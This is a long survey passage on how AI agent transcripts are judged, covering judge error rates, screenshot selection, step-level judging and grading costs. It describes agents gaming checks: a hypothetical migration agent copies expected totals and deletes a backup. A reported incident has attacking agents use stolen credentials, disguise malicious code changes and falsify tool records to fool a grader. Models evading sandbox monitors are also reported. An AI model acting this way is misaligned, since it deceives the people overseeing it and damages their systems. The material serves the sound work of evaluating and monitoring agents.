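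3. For each criterion, the verifier keeps the k screenshots with the highest scores. It breaks ties in favour of later screenshots, which are more likely to show the current state. If a screenshot scores above 7, the verifier can drop earlier ones that score below 5.
4. Further calls examine the selected screenshots and extract the evidence for each criterion.
5. The verifier has already scored the rubric once from the text of the agent's actions. It now scores it again with the visual evidence, and where the two conflict, it believes the screenshots.

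In one example, the agent had to find the face wash that a men's magazine rated best and then buy it on Amazon. Screenshot 9 scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for progress with the purchase, while screenshot 13 scored 0 and 10. Most matrices have this staircase shape because agents tend to work through a task in order.

A single ranking could select many screenshots about one requirement and few about another. Selecting screenshots separately for each criterion prevents this and also lets the verifier check small details. In one episode, the agent reported a 6.2% improvement from a research paper, but the screenshot of the abstract showed 2.8%.

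The selection is still narrow. A typical episode had 47 screenshots and three criteria, with k set to 5. Some served more than one criterion, so the verifier examined ten different screenshots. It looked at the other 37 only to score their relevance.

### Error rates on human-labelled episodes

Rosset and colleagues compared the three judges on two sets of episodes by Fara-7B, a small web agent. In-house experts labelled 140 episodes and outside annotators labelled 106. The table shows how well the judges' verdicts on the outcome matched those labels.

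| Judge and model | False acceptance, in-house | Kappa, in-house | False acceptance, outside | Kappa, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 0.31 | 60% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 0.43 | 28% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 0.44 | 40% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 0.33 | 26% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 0.64 | 8% | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier is the strictest and most accurate of the three, but it rejected 32% of the good in-house episodes and 31% of the good outside ones.

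The verifier probably performs worse than its results on either set suggest. Its designer used the in-house set to measure progress over 32 rounds of changes, so the 1% comes from episodes the verifier was tuned on. The published rates also imply that only 59 of those episodes had failed. By the rule of three, even if the verifier had accepted none of those 59, its false acceptance rate could still be about 5%.

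The outside annotators first judged each episode on their own, then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons and could revise their labels. The table uses the revised labels. On the original labels, the verifier's kappa with the annotators was only 0.39, below the 0.57 between annotators. Of the 34 outcome judgments they changed, 33 moved towards the verifier's. Many of these changes were surely right. For example, one annotator had missed a cheaper Porsche that was visible in the search results. But the annotators did not see the verdicts of WebJudge or WebVoyager's judge.

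WebJudge also doesn't read the agent's answer, a limitation that has little to do with how it selects steps. It therefore can't detect when an agent finds the right information but never reports it, which Rosset and colleagues count as a failure. Xue and colleagues had their annotators work from the actions and screenshots, which may partly explain why WebJudge did better in their tests.

*StructAgent* (2026) reports a much lower error rate for a similar judge, with 4.7% false positives. However, that is 7 out of all 150 episodes, so the share of failed episodes that the judge passed must be higher.

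### How much of the improvement comes from selection

Rosset and colleagues credit the Universal Verifier's advantage to the way it scores screenshots. They show that a newer model doesn't fully explain the advantage. Moving WebJudge from o4-mini to GPT-5.2 cut its false acceptance rate on the in-house set from 22% to 7%, but raised its false rejection rate from 33% to 57% and lowered its kappa.

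The Universal Verifier still differs in several other ways, since it has a rubric, reads the final answer, scores everything twice and searches for side effects. Ablations that changed one part at a time partly separate the effects of these differences on the in-house set.

| Set-up | False acceptance | False rejection | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| Universal Verifier, o4-mini writes and scores the rubric | 15% | 25% | 0.59 |
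| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 writes the rubric and o4-mini scores it | 7% | 25% | 0.66 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 does both | 0% | 28% | 0.68 |

If the changes are counted in this order, the Universal Verifier's design accounts for 0.15 of the 0.24 gain in kappa, a better rubric for 0.07 and a stronger scorer for 0.02. The split depends on the model. When the starting point is WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o, the design adds 0.22, the better rubric 0.01 and the stronger scorer 0.14.

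No ablation removes selection from the design while keeping everything else. Selection may also matter less than the paper suggests. With GPT-5.2, WebVoyager's judge, which doesn't select steps by relevance, had a higher kappa than WebJudge on both sets, though its access to the final answer may explain the difference.

Other researchers have come closer to isolating the effect of selection, with mixed results. Wan and colleagues always included the decisive screenshot and added others from the same episode. The judge got worse as they added more screenshots, but adding meaningless images of the same size did no harm. So irrelevant steps can distract a judge, and leaving them out helps if the judge keeps the decisive one. In contrast, *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that dense video of an episode worked better than sparse snapshots, raising one small model's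 accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7%.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) reports perhaps the most direct test. Its judge, Sauron, retrieves small pieces of the transcript and the final state, and a separate checker compares each claim with its source. Giving Sauron the full transcript instead of small pieces raised its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by 0.01 and tripled its cost. Removing the transcript entirely lowered F1 by 0.15. For a strong model, selection therefore seems to save a lot of reading without making the verdicts more accurate.

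### AgentHorizon: judges that open what they want

In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do better when they can choose which steps to open. They built 1,373 judging tasks from 166 hours of recordings of people working in 112 desktop applications. The median task has 121 steps and the longest has 358.

To create bad cases, annotators wrote two closely related instructions and recorded themselves following each one. A recording makes a good case when paired with its own instruction and a bad case when paired with the other. In one bad case of 115 steps, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangular accent, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon. The later recolouring and exporting steps look correct. After review, 523 good cases and 850 bad ones remained.

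When Qwen 3.6 27B judged the recordings without the instruction, it could not tell good cases from bad ones and passed about 99% of both. A judge that had the instruction but only the last screenshot reached a balanced accuracy of 49.1%, no better than chance.

The researchers set aside 162 tasks for development. They then had each of three open models judge every remaining task eight times, and put the 528 tasks with at least six wrong verdicts out of 24 into a hard set. The other 683 form an easier set. In the table, "direct" means the judge received the whole episode in one request.

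| Judge | Good cases right, hard set | Bad cases right, hard set | Balanced accuracy, hard set | Balanced accuracy, easier set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.5 direct | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro direct | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 94.6% |
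| Qwen 3.6 27B with tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B direct | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% | 96.0% |

GPT-5.5 with tools was the best judge, but it still passed one in ten bad cases and rejected more than a quarter of the good ones. Tools made it more accurate on both good and bad cases. Giving Qwen tools raised its false rejection rate from 6% to 25% and helped it catch only a few more bad cases. Newer models may well do better.

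On average, GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per task, Qwen opened six and Gemini opened 30. Gemini did slightly worse than GPT-5.5, so looking at more screenshots doesn't guarantee a better verdict.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of selection either. The direct judges saw shrunken screenshots, and Qwen and Gemini saw them merged in groups of four. The software around the model also affects accuracy. With tools, Qwen's balanced accuracy ranged from 51.2% to 71.6% across three programs.

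The hard set may also be biased against Qwen with tools, because it consists of tasks that other tool-using judges, including another Qwen model, often got wrong. The easier set has the opposite bias, yet Qwen still did 2.4 points better without tools. Tools therefore seem to hurt this model, though perhaps by less than the 7.2 points on the hard set.

Access to a live environment has similarly uneven effects. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge that explores the environment after the agent has finished. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the judge passed 13.9% of failed episodes, compared with 27.9% for an ordinary vision-language judge. However, it gave no verdict on 22% of the episodes, and the scoring counts those as failures, which can only lower the share of failed episodes it passes.

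### Results by type of mistake

Lù and colleagues sort the bad cases into three types. In a critical mistake, the recording doesn't achieve the main goal. In a bad side effect, it achieves the goal but includes an unrequested action that causes cost or risk. In a misunderstanding, it gets a detail wrong without causing outside harm. The percentages show how often, over the whole benchmark, a tool-using judge both marked the case as a failure and named the right type.

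| Type | Cases | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical mistake | 273 | 77.7% | 57.5% | 75.8% | 60.4% |
| Bad side effect | 232 | 24.1% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 5.6% |
| Misunderstanding | 339 | 72.9% | 87.3% | 71.4% | 74.3% |

The figures for side effects are very low, at least for GPT-5.5, mostly because it usually failed these cases but labeled the problem as something else. It correctly gave a failing grade to about 271 of the 301 bad cases in the hard set, and 107 of those 301 are side effects. Even if all 30 of its errors were on side effects, it must have failed at least 77 of the 107, or 72%.

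The make-up of the hard set is better evidence of what judges miss. It contains 52% of the side effects outside the development set, 48% of the misunderstandings and only 20% of the critical mistakes. Side effects are thus much harder to judge than critical mistakes, but barely harder than misunderstandings. In one case that Claude Opus 4.7 passed and GPT-5.5 failed, the person finished the project work and then posted an update to a channel for all staff.

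Swapped instructions are an imperfect substitute for real agent failures. As Lù and colleagues acknowledge, the people in the recordings were competent and did what they meant to do, so there are no loops, crashes or gradual drift. The cases also contain no final report, so a judge never has to catch a false one. Nobody in the recordings was trying to fool a grader either.

The side effects are also more closely related to the task than many real ones would be. Annotators planned each one as a difference between two instructions, so a judge can find it by comparing the instruction with the main events of the recording. That comparison wouldn't reveal a side effect like a deleted backup. But these near misses could be harder to judge than an agent that gets stuck. The good cases are unusually clean, because reviewers excluded 327 of the original 850 over doubts they couldn't resolve.

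### Why relevance misses the deleted backup

Suppose the company grades its migration with a relevance matrix, k = 2, and three criteria that don't mention other files or where the totals came from. The scores below are invented but seem reasonable.

| Step | All records arrived | File gives every region's total | Report lists missing records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90: copies the customer table | 7 | 1 | 0 |
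| 130: opens the checking script | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 134: writes the totals | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 260: deletes the backup folder | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 380: counts the rows in the new database | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 400: writes the final report | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The judge examines steps 90, 134, 380 and 400. If it also applied the Universal Verifier's rule for dropping early screenshots, a larger k wouldn't add the two bad steps, 130 and 260. Step 130 scores below 5 and comes before step 134, which scores 9. Step 260 likewise comes before step 380, which scores 10. The rule makes sense for finding the current state of something, but it can drop the evidence of a shortcut, because a shortcut happens before the result it produces.

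The low score for step 260 is correct, because deleting an unrelated folder has almost no bearing on whether the records arrived. A better model would give it the same score, so the selection would keep missing deletions like this one. If the agent deleted one folder in each of 1,000 migrations, checking 40 random steps from each would find about 100 of the deletions, while selecting steps by relevance might find none.

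The judge's instructions often reinforce this. WebJudge scores a screenshot by whether it shows steps or evidence needed for the task. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tells its tool-using judge to focus on the primary goal. A judge in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) graded a real customer data migration by counting rows, checking ID numbers and required fields, and comparing individual records with the task data. All of those checks could succeed in the invented migration too, with the backup gone. (The judge found clear evidence of success, then failed the episode anyway because someone had told it that an expert had verified a failure.)

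Some designs reduce the problem. WebJudge and the Universal Verifier select among the screenshots but receive the full list of actions, so either could detect a delete command in that list. The Universal Verifier also searches separately for side effects. *AgentRewardBench* asks its judge whether any unnecessary actions could have had unintended effects, though the judge has little visual evidence.

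With the earlier rubric's criterion about other files, step 260 would score close to 10, but no single step can show that nothing else was damaged. Sanayei and colleagues note that a search with no results doesn't prove that something is missing from the parts the judge never opened. When they asked Sauron to rule out 21 kinds of error anywhere in a transcript, it had to read so much that it cost two to three times as much as judges that read each transcript in one or two calls. It still found only 73% of the marked error locations in research tasks and 43% in coding tasks.

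## Reading the full transcript

A judge that has to rule out damage anywhere in an episode may as well read the whole transcript. In the migration, the judge would then see both the opening of the checking script (step 130) and the deletion of the backup (step 260). It would still have to pick them out from 398 other steps, and the transcript would have to record them accurately.

### From a question to labels

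"Did the agent cheat?" is too vague a question for people or models to answer consistently, so Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a specific purpose. The purpose determines which mistakes the reader can tolerate. A company that wants to know whether its agent ever deletes a database should flag anything doubtful, because it expects few cases and people can check each alarm by hand. A researcher who wants to know whether agents that test their own code succeed more often needs a more careful search, because false alarms and misses both distort the comparison.

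The next step is to make sure the log contains the information needed to answer the question. Kirgis and colleagues want it to include the instructions and tools, every action and its result, and the model's reasoning. They also want it to include the grader's input, rubric and decision, since the grading may be at fault.

Then someone writes a rubric, which here assigns a label instead of points. Kirgis and colleagues start with a general question, read example transcripts, and narrow the question into a series of conditions. One of their rubrics is for episodes where a customer talks an agent into breaking company policy. An episode gets this label if a policy forbids what the customer wants, the customer pushes for it anyway, and the agent gives in because of that pressure. An agent that wrongly cancels a booking without any pressure doesn't count. On 13 tasks from tau-Bench Airline, GPT-4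 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had similar pass rates.

For the copied totals, a rubric could have the reader find every step that writes a total and look for an earlier step that computed it from the migrated records. If there isn't one, the label is "copied". A person can follow these instructions as well as a model can, so both can label the same transcripts.

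That comparison tests the rubric. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that people label a balanced sample from each class, preferably of transcripts that nobody used to refine the rubric. A balanced sample is good at revealing false alarms but poor at revealing misses when faults are rare. Suppose a model flags 20 of 1,000 migrations, and people then read those 20 and another 20 that the model passed. They confirm 18 of the flagged ones and find one fault among the rest. Because they read only 20 of the 980 passed migrations, that one fault represents an estimated 49. The estimated total is then 67 faulty migrations, of which the model caught 18, or 27%. Even if all 20 of the passed migrations they read were clean, more than 100 of the 980 could still be faulty.

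The last step is to compare the labels with the grades. If nearly all the shortcuts are in episodes that failed anyway, they haven't inflated the score much. Otherwise the analyst can calculate a *risk ratio*, the success rate with the behaviour divided by the success rate without it. If 75% of migrations with copied totals pass and 50% of the others do, the ratio is 1.5. This doesn't prove that copying caused the higher pass rate, since agents might copy more often on easier tasks. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

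### What 6,390 transcripts revealed

The UK AI Security Institute read its 6,390 cybersecurity transcripts in several ways. The transcripts came from nine models that each attempted 71 tasks ten times. People first read some of the failed attempts and noticed that some models refused to work, while others gave up or repeated themselves. The researchers then looked for the same patterns in all the transcripts.

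Simple counts were surprisingly informative. By counting messages, the researchers found the model that did little but refuse in about 30% of its transcripts, because those transcripts were about 800 messages long. The same model used the tool for submitting answers 60,000 times in 710 attempts, often to submit a refusal. Three other models wrote very long messages, with a median of nearly 1,000 characters, and made fewer tool calls when they did so. This was often a sign that the model had given up. One of these messages began "My dearest friend" and called the obstacle insurmountable.

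For subtler patterns, the researchers used a language model, GPT-4.1. They gave it one message at a time with a statement, such as a claim that the task can't be solved, and asked only whether the message contained something equivalent. They had first given it whole transcripts, but going message by message was more reliable. They spot-checked the answers but didn't measure an error rate.

Almost none of these scans flagged one of the newest models, yet a keyword search found a usage-policy warning in 31% of its transcripts and a stock refusal in 10%. The scans covered only 20 tasks and reported the share of messages, so a single refusal in a long transcript would barely raise the figure. For rare faults, counting the transcripts that contain at least one is more useful.

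The scans also covered only the models' written commentary, not their tool calls or hidden reasoning. A scan like this would miss steps 130 and 260 of the migration unless the agent mentioned them.

The study showed that one model's pass rate was a poor measure of its ability, because the model hadn't attempted about a third of the tasks. The study couldn't show how many of those tasks the model would have solved. All nine models date from May 2025 or earlier, so these failures may be much rarer now.

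### Judging every step and then combining the results

Reading message by message leaves the problem of reaching a verdict on the whole episode. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation*, describe a two-stage judge for phone agents called CRATE. In the first stage, a model receives the task, one action and the screenshot from just before it:

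(c_i, e_i) = judge(task, s_(i−1), a_i).

Here c_i describes what on the screen is relevant to the task, and e_i describes the effect the action should have. The model doesn't see the next screenshot at this point, so e_i is a prediction. In the second stage, the model receives all the descriptions and the last screenshot:

verdict = judge(task, all c_i and e_i, s_T).

It lists the conditions that the task sets and fails the episode if the evidence for any of them is missing or unclear.

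Yang and colleagues compared this with two simpler inputs on 62 episodes from a real phone, 24 of which had succeeded. The rates below follow from their published precision and recall.

| Model | Input for the verdict | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Step descriptions and last screenshot | 21% | 8% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | All screenshots and actions at once | 68% | 0% | 66% |
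| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Last screenshot only | 5% | 38% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | Step descriptions and last screenshot | 18% | 21% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | All screenshots and actions at once | 21% | 21% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | Last screenshot only | 3% | 54% | 72% |

When Qwen read the full transcript at once, it passed all the good episodes and two thirds of the bad ones, so it judged worse than it did with only the last screenshot. Judging step by step fixed most of this problem. For GPT-4o, judging step by step made a difference of one episode out of 62. The method seems to help models that handle long inputs poorly. Both models are old, so current ones might gain little from it.

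CRATE-S, a version for safety, looks for risky actions without being told the task. In a test on 204 episodes, Qwen found 68 of the 102 unsafe ones with CRATE-S, compared with 25 when it judged the screenshots and actions directly. Its false alarms rose from 12 to 25. GPT-4o went from 53 to 92 unsafe episodes found, but its false alarms more than doubled and its balanced accuracy only rose from 61% to 62%, so it had mostly become more likely to flag any episode, safe or unsafe. Neither model was good at identifying the first unsafe step. On a scale where 100 means always naming that step exactly, and being five steps off earns nothing, the better of the two scored 28.8.

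The simplest way to combine step verdicts, failing an episode if any step looks bad, hardly works for long episodes. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of good steps, about 98% of flawless 400-step episodes will have at least one flag. To keep that figure below 5%, the judge could wrongly flag no more than about one good step in 7,800. CRATE instead leaves the overall decision to a second model call, which can dismiss false alarms but may also dismiss correct flags.

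Judging steps independently can also hide the connections between them. To address this, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, split research agents' work into single actions and claims, check each claim against the sources the agent had retrieved, and store the supported claims. The judge then receives the relevant earlier findings with each later action, so it can detect a step that looks sensible but builds on something the agent made up.

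This would still not catch the copied totals. Every figure in the reconciliation file has a source, the checking script, so a judge that verifies only that the agent's claims have support would accept them. The judge also has to determine where the figures were supposed to come from.

Small, specific questions seem easier for people to agree on. Two annotators labelled the same 20 research trajectories, about 8,800 actions, claims and other units in total, with a kappa of 0.83. Rosset and colleagues' annotators reached only 0.57 when they judged whether a whole web episode had succeeded, although the tasks were different. Zhan and colleagues then used the labels to improve their automated judge over three rounds, so its good final score against them isn't an independent test. The part of the judge that verifies claims was right 95.2% and 87.3% of the time on two public fact-checking datasets.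 With about 440 units in a trajectory, even the higher figure would mean about 20 wrong labels per trajectory.

### Violations in plain sight

A model can also have all the evidence and still miss a violation. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 agent tasks, 86 of which have rules against particular actions. A script checks the agent's tool calls and the servers' own logs against these rules, and a single violation sets the episode's score to zero.

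To see whether a language model could do the same job, Ye and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the whole conversation, including every tool call, and the grader's source code. Their full grading system found 27 safety violations across more than 2,000 episodes by five agents, and the model missed 12 of them (44%). It was better at catching failures to recover from technical errors, missing 15 of 118, probably because error codes are easy to see in the text.

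When Ye and colleagues gave the model judge the server logs, it still missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms. So the script's advantage came from executing the checks, not from having the logs. A script compares every call with every rule, while the model sometimes skipped a rule or excused the agent's behavior. The paper calls the model judge "trajectory-opaque", which is an odd description because the judge receives every tool call. The result shows that access to the full transcript isn't enough.

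The 44% is based on 27 violations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 63%. A stronger model, or several readings by the same one, might miss fewer. The comparison also favours the script because the rules define most of the violations. If an agent did harm that no rule covered, the script would pass it, and this test wouldn't credit the model for noticing it.

### Accuracy and length

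*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge agent transcripts of different lengths. Each of its 1,171 test cases has two transcripts for the same task, and the judge has to pick the better one. The best judge was right 70% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy held up fairly well below 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance.

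The below-chance results for inputs above 32,000 tokens may come from only a few cases. The longest single transcript in the benchmark has 29,622 tokens, so any input above 32,000 must consist of two transcripts side by side, and few pairs can be that long because no category averages more than about 6,600 tokens per transcript. Models that scored each transcript separately declined less steeply. A judge given one transcript of 32,000 tokens might therefore do better than the figures suggest. The general decline with length is still believable, since Xue and colleagues had found that two of three web judges agreed less with people as episodes grew longer.

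Some of the judges' errors would also matter in the migration. In long conversations, judges often failed to penalise a harmful act at the end if many helpful turns came before it, so they could easily fail to penalise an agent that deletes a folder after 259 useful steps. They also tended to reward an agent for completing the original plan after the user had changed the request.

Splitting the transcript keeps each input short but, like sampling in windows, can separate related events. If the agent had opened the script at step 20 and written the totals at step 134, a judge that reads 50 steps at a time would need notes from the first 50 steps to connect the two. Another option is to let the judge choose which steps to open, although *AgentHorizon* found that this helped some models and hurt others.

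### Reading about 1,300 transcripts with AI agents

Real incidents can produce far longer records than these benchmarks. When Wijk and two colleagues investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, they had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all.

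The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. In each of twelve sweeps, the model searched every part of every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as joining the attack or deceiving people. It listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, went back to the transcripts for context, and wrote reports. The reports came to well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they mostly read passages the agents had picked out, and they did not have time to use much of the output from some sweeps.

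The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for a while. One left a large part of the data out of an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one episode, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocent-sounding description. The agent that summarised the episode didn't make clear that the proposal was deceptive.

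Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the reading. The researchers saw no specific case of it lying for the other agents, but weren't confident they would have noticed. Still, they think an investigation on this scale would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time available.

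Some of their conclusions are better supported than others. For example, Hugging Face's account matches the transcripts on when the agents lost access. The accounts of what the agents wanted depend much more on which anecdotes the model chose and how it told them.

### False and missing records

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, were also partly false because the agents had falsified tool records in them. The agents did this while looking for ways to fool the grader that they wrongly expected to read their transcripts.

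All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments and easy to recognise, yet an earlier sweep for deception had missed them. The investigators discovered some only in follow-up analysis and then added a sweep for tampering, which led them to the 96 transcripts. Even that sweep missed several cases, so the true share is probably above 7%. More skilful falsification might leave no detectable trace. Many agents had tried to alter entries after the event, but the investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded during the period they studied, which ended on July 13.

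Most of the transcripts were missing a little activity too, as the check of 100 messages had indicated. They had no timestamps for individual actions, which made it hard to tell who had influenced whom. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to look up the date or time. In tests, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was around nine hours. The method is least reliable where these lookups are rare.

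A falsified record would defeat every method that relies on the transcript. If the migration agent could fake an honest calculation of the totals in its transcript, even a perfect reader would pass the reconciliation file. Separate server logs that the agent can't reach would give the company something to compare the transcript with. Such logs added little in *Claw-Eval* because the judge already had the relevant tool calls.

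### Reasoning that reveals less

Many transcripts include the model's written reasoning, which can reveal an intention before the agent acts on it. The agents in the July incident openly discussed their plans to fool the grader. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that manipulated their own reasoning to deceive the grader and found none.

That openness may not last. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. For example, when told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

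Incriminating reasoning is still strong evidence for a grader, but innocent reasoning is now weaker evidence than it was. If the migration agent wrote "I'll copy the expected totals", that would settle the question. If it opened the script without saying why, the judge would have to rely on steps 130 and 134 alone.

### Who judges the judge

Kirgis and colleagues discuss an objection to reading full transcripts. Doing so on a large scale requires language models and complicated rubrics, which have many of the faults that made the original grading unreliable. A second model could check the first, but it would need checking too, and this could go on forever. Reading also costs money that an evaluator could spend on more tasks.

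They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a limited amount of text is much simpler than acting coherently for thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent may still be a competent judge. They claim only that such a judge provides valuable information at a reasonable cost, not that its verdicts are always right.

Kirgis and colleagues' own results give this some support. When they looked for faulty tasks in tau-Bench Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the 25 tasks they finally judged faulty and 9 of the 25 they judged sound, a kappa of about 0.60 with their verdicts. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the faulty tasks and 12 of the sound ones, a kappa of about 0.44. A separate team at Amazon had checked the same benchmark by hand, and its kappa with Kirgis and colleagues was 0.64, only slightly higher than Sonnet's. However, Kirgis and colleagues made their final decisions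 after the models had produced initial labels, which may have influenced those decisions.

These models worked well as a first filter because they missed very little and people could dismiss the false alarms. The reply is less convincing in other cases. The judge in *Claw-Eval* missed almost half of the violations even though it had specific rules and the complete conversation. The agents in the Hugging Face investigation had a much more open-ended job, and their human supervisors couldn't check most of what the agents wrote.

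The regress stops if somebody can check the verdict against something other than another model's opinion. For the deleted backup, the company can look at the disk. For the copied totals, a person has to read a few of the steps before step 134, in a transcript that the agent couldn't alter.

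## What each method costs and how to combine them

If a person checks even a few steps of every transcript, they spend most of that time on episodes with nothing wrong. A company with 1,000 migrations to grade needs to know what each kind of grading costs and which episodes need the expensive kinds.

### What graders have spent per episode

Several of the studies already described also recorded their costs, and two others add figures. In *Dr.Credit*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained research agents and timed the scoring with and without judgments of intermediate steps. In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a language-model judge with a set of simple formulas as ways to pick good training examples from a huge collection of coding transcripts.

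| What the judge graded | Judge | Cost per episode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research report only | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2.40 seconds | Zhu and colleagues |
| Research report and tool steps | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.03 seconds | Zhu and colleagues |
| Final state of a phone | Script written by Gemini 3 Flash | 60 seconds, 16,200 tokens | *VeriCUA* |
| Final state of a phone, explored step by step | Gemini 3 Flash | 97 seconds, 39,200 tokens | *VeriCUA* |
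| Coding transcript | Formulas, no language model | 0.043 seconds | Li and colleagues |
| Coding transcript | GPT-4o | About $0.07 | Li and colleagues |
| Desktop recording, median 121 steps | Six commercial models with tools | $0.09 to $0.66 | Lù and colleagues |
| Desktop recording, median 121 steps | Professional reviewers | 15 minutes | Lù and colleagues |
| Research trajectory, about 440 actions and claims | Trained annotator | 1.25 to 2.5 hours | Zhan and colleagues |
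| Incident transcript, often millions of tokens | Three investigators and many AI agents | Up to 7 minutes of human time on site, plus model use | Wijk and colleagues |

These rows aren't directly comparable, because some give waiting time, some working time and some money. The 7 cents per transcript is estimated from token counts and prices ($2,750 for 38,382 transcripts), and none of those transcripts was longer than about 33,000 tokens. The annotators' hours are for a single pass, which took 25 to 50 hours for 20 trajectories, or 10 to 20 seconds for each action or claim. The last row assumes that all three investigators worked eight hours on each of their six days at OpenAI. It leaves out the cost of having a model read every part of about 1,300 transcripts twelve times, which may well have been the larger expense.

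The judges also did different amounts of work. The 15-minute figure comes from 212.5 hours spent on 850 bad cases, in which reviewers confirmed that a recording didn't satisfy its instruction and classified the mistake. The recordings average almost 12 minutes, so the reviewers had little time beyond watching them. Two other rounds of review took 1.70 and 1.20 hours per recording. A dependable human label may therefore take closer to three hours than 15 minutes, although reviewers probably spent some of that time checking the quality of the recordings themselves.

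Even so, human reviewers cost far more than models. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour (an assumed figure), a 15-minute review costs $15, more than 20 times as much as the most expensive model judge in the table. Among the models, a higher price didn't mean better verdicts. GPT-5.5 did best on the hard cases at $0.40 per recording, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $0.62 and Claude Opus 4.7 cost $0.66.

The rows for end products all use automated judges, but a professional comparing two architectural plans will need far longer than a script that checks a phone.

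The two *Dr.Credit* rows use the same judge model, so they give the clearest comparison between grading only the result and grading the steps too. Scoring the steps added 29 judge calls per episode and made scoring almost ten times slower. But training took 64 hours with step scores, compared with 75 hours without them. The scoring ran while other episodes were still in progress, and the agent learned to finish its research in fewer turns. A company that grades agents without training them would still need the extra judge calls but wouldn't save any training time.

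### Writing a rubric and applying it

The table mostly shows what it costs to apply a grading method that already exists. If writing and testing a rubric costs F, applying it costs v per episode, and the company grades m episodes, then

cost per episode = F/m + v.

Suppose the migration rubric takes ten hours to write at $60 an hour, or $600 in total. That adds $0.60 per episode for 1,000 migrations but $120 per episode for five. If a person can read a full transcript in an hour, reading all five costs $300, half as much as writing the rubric.

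The fixed preparation time can be large even for an automated judge. Zhan and colleagues report that the three rounds of labelling they used to refine theirs took 150 to 300 hours. They then graded six agents on 100 questions each, so preparation took 15 to 30 minutes per graded trajectory, not counting model calls. The time doesn't look wasted, though, because the share of reviewed items with a discrepancy fell from 71% in the first round to about 4% in the third.

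Scripts also require some one-time work. When *VeriCUA* checks a phone, it spends about half of the time writing the checks, which it can reuse when an agent attempts the same task again. Reuse would save time for a company that runs the same migration for many customers, but not for one that gives its agent a new kind of task every day.

### Judging in stages

*Staged grading* starts with cheap evidence and continues only if that evidence doesn't settle the matter. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a judge for desktop and phone agents that works in three stages:

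1. The judge reads the task, the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary leaves out the agent's plans, which may be mistaken. If the evidence is clear, the judge gives its verdict and stops.
2. If the result is unclear, the judge opens earlier screenshots of its choice.
3. If the recording can't settle the question, the judge probes the environment. It can run commands or short programs, or operate the applications itself.

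The judge also states whether its confidence is low, medium or high.

They tested it on Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at 361 desktop tasks. The table compares it with versions that lack some of the tools and with two simpler judges. All of them used the same model.

| Evidence available | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, script labels | Screenshots read | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot | 73.8% | 70.2% | 1 | Not given |
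| Last 15 screenshots | 83.7% | 77.2% | 14.1 | 832 |
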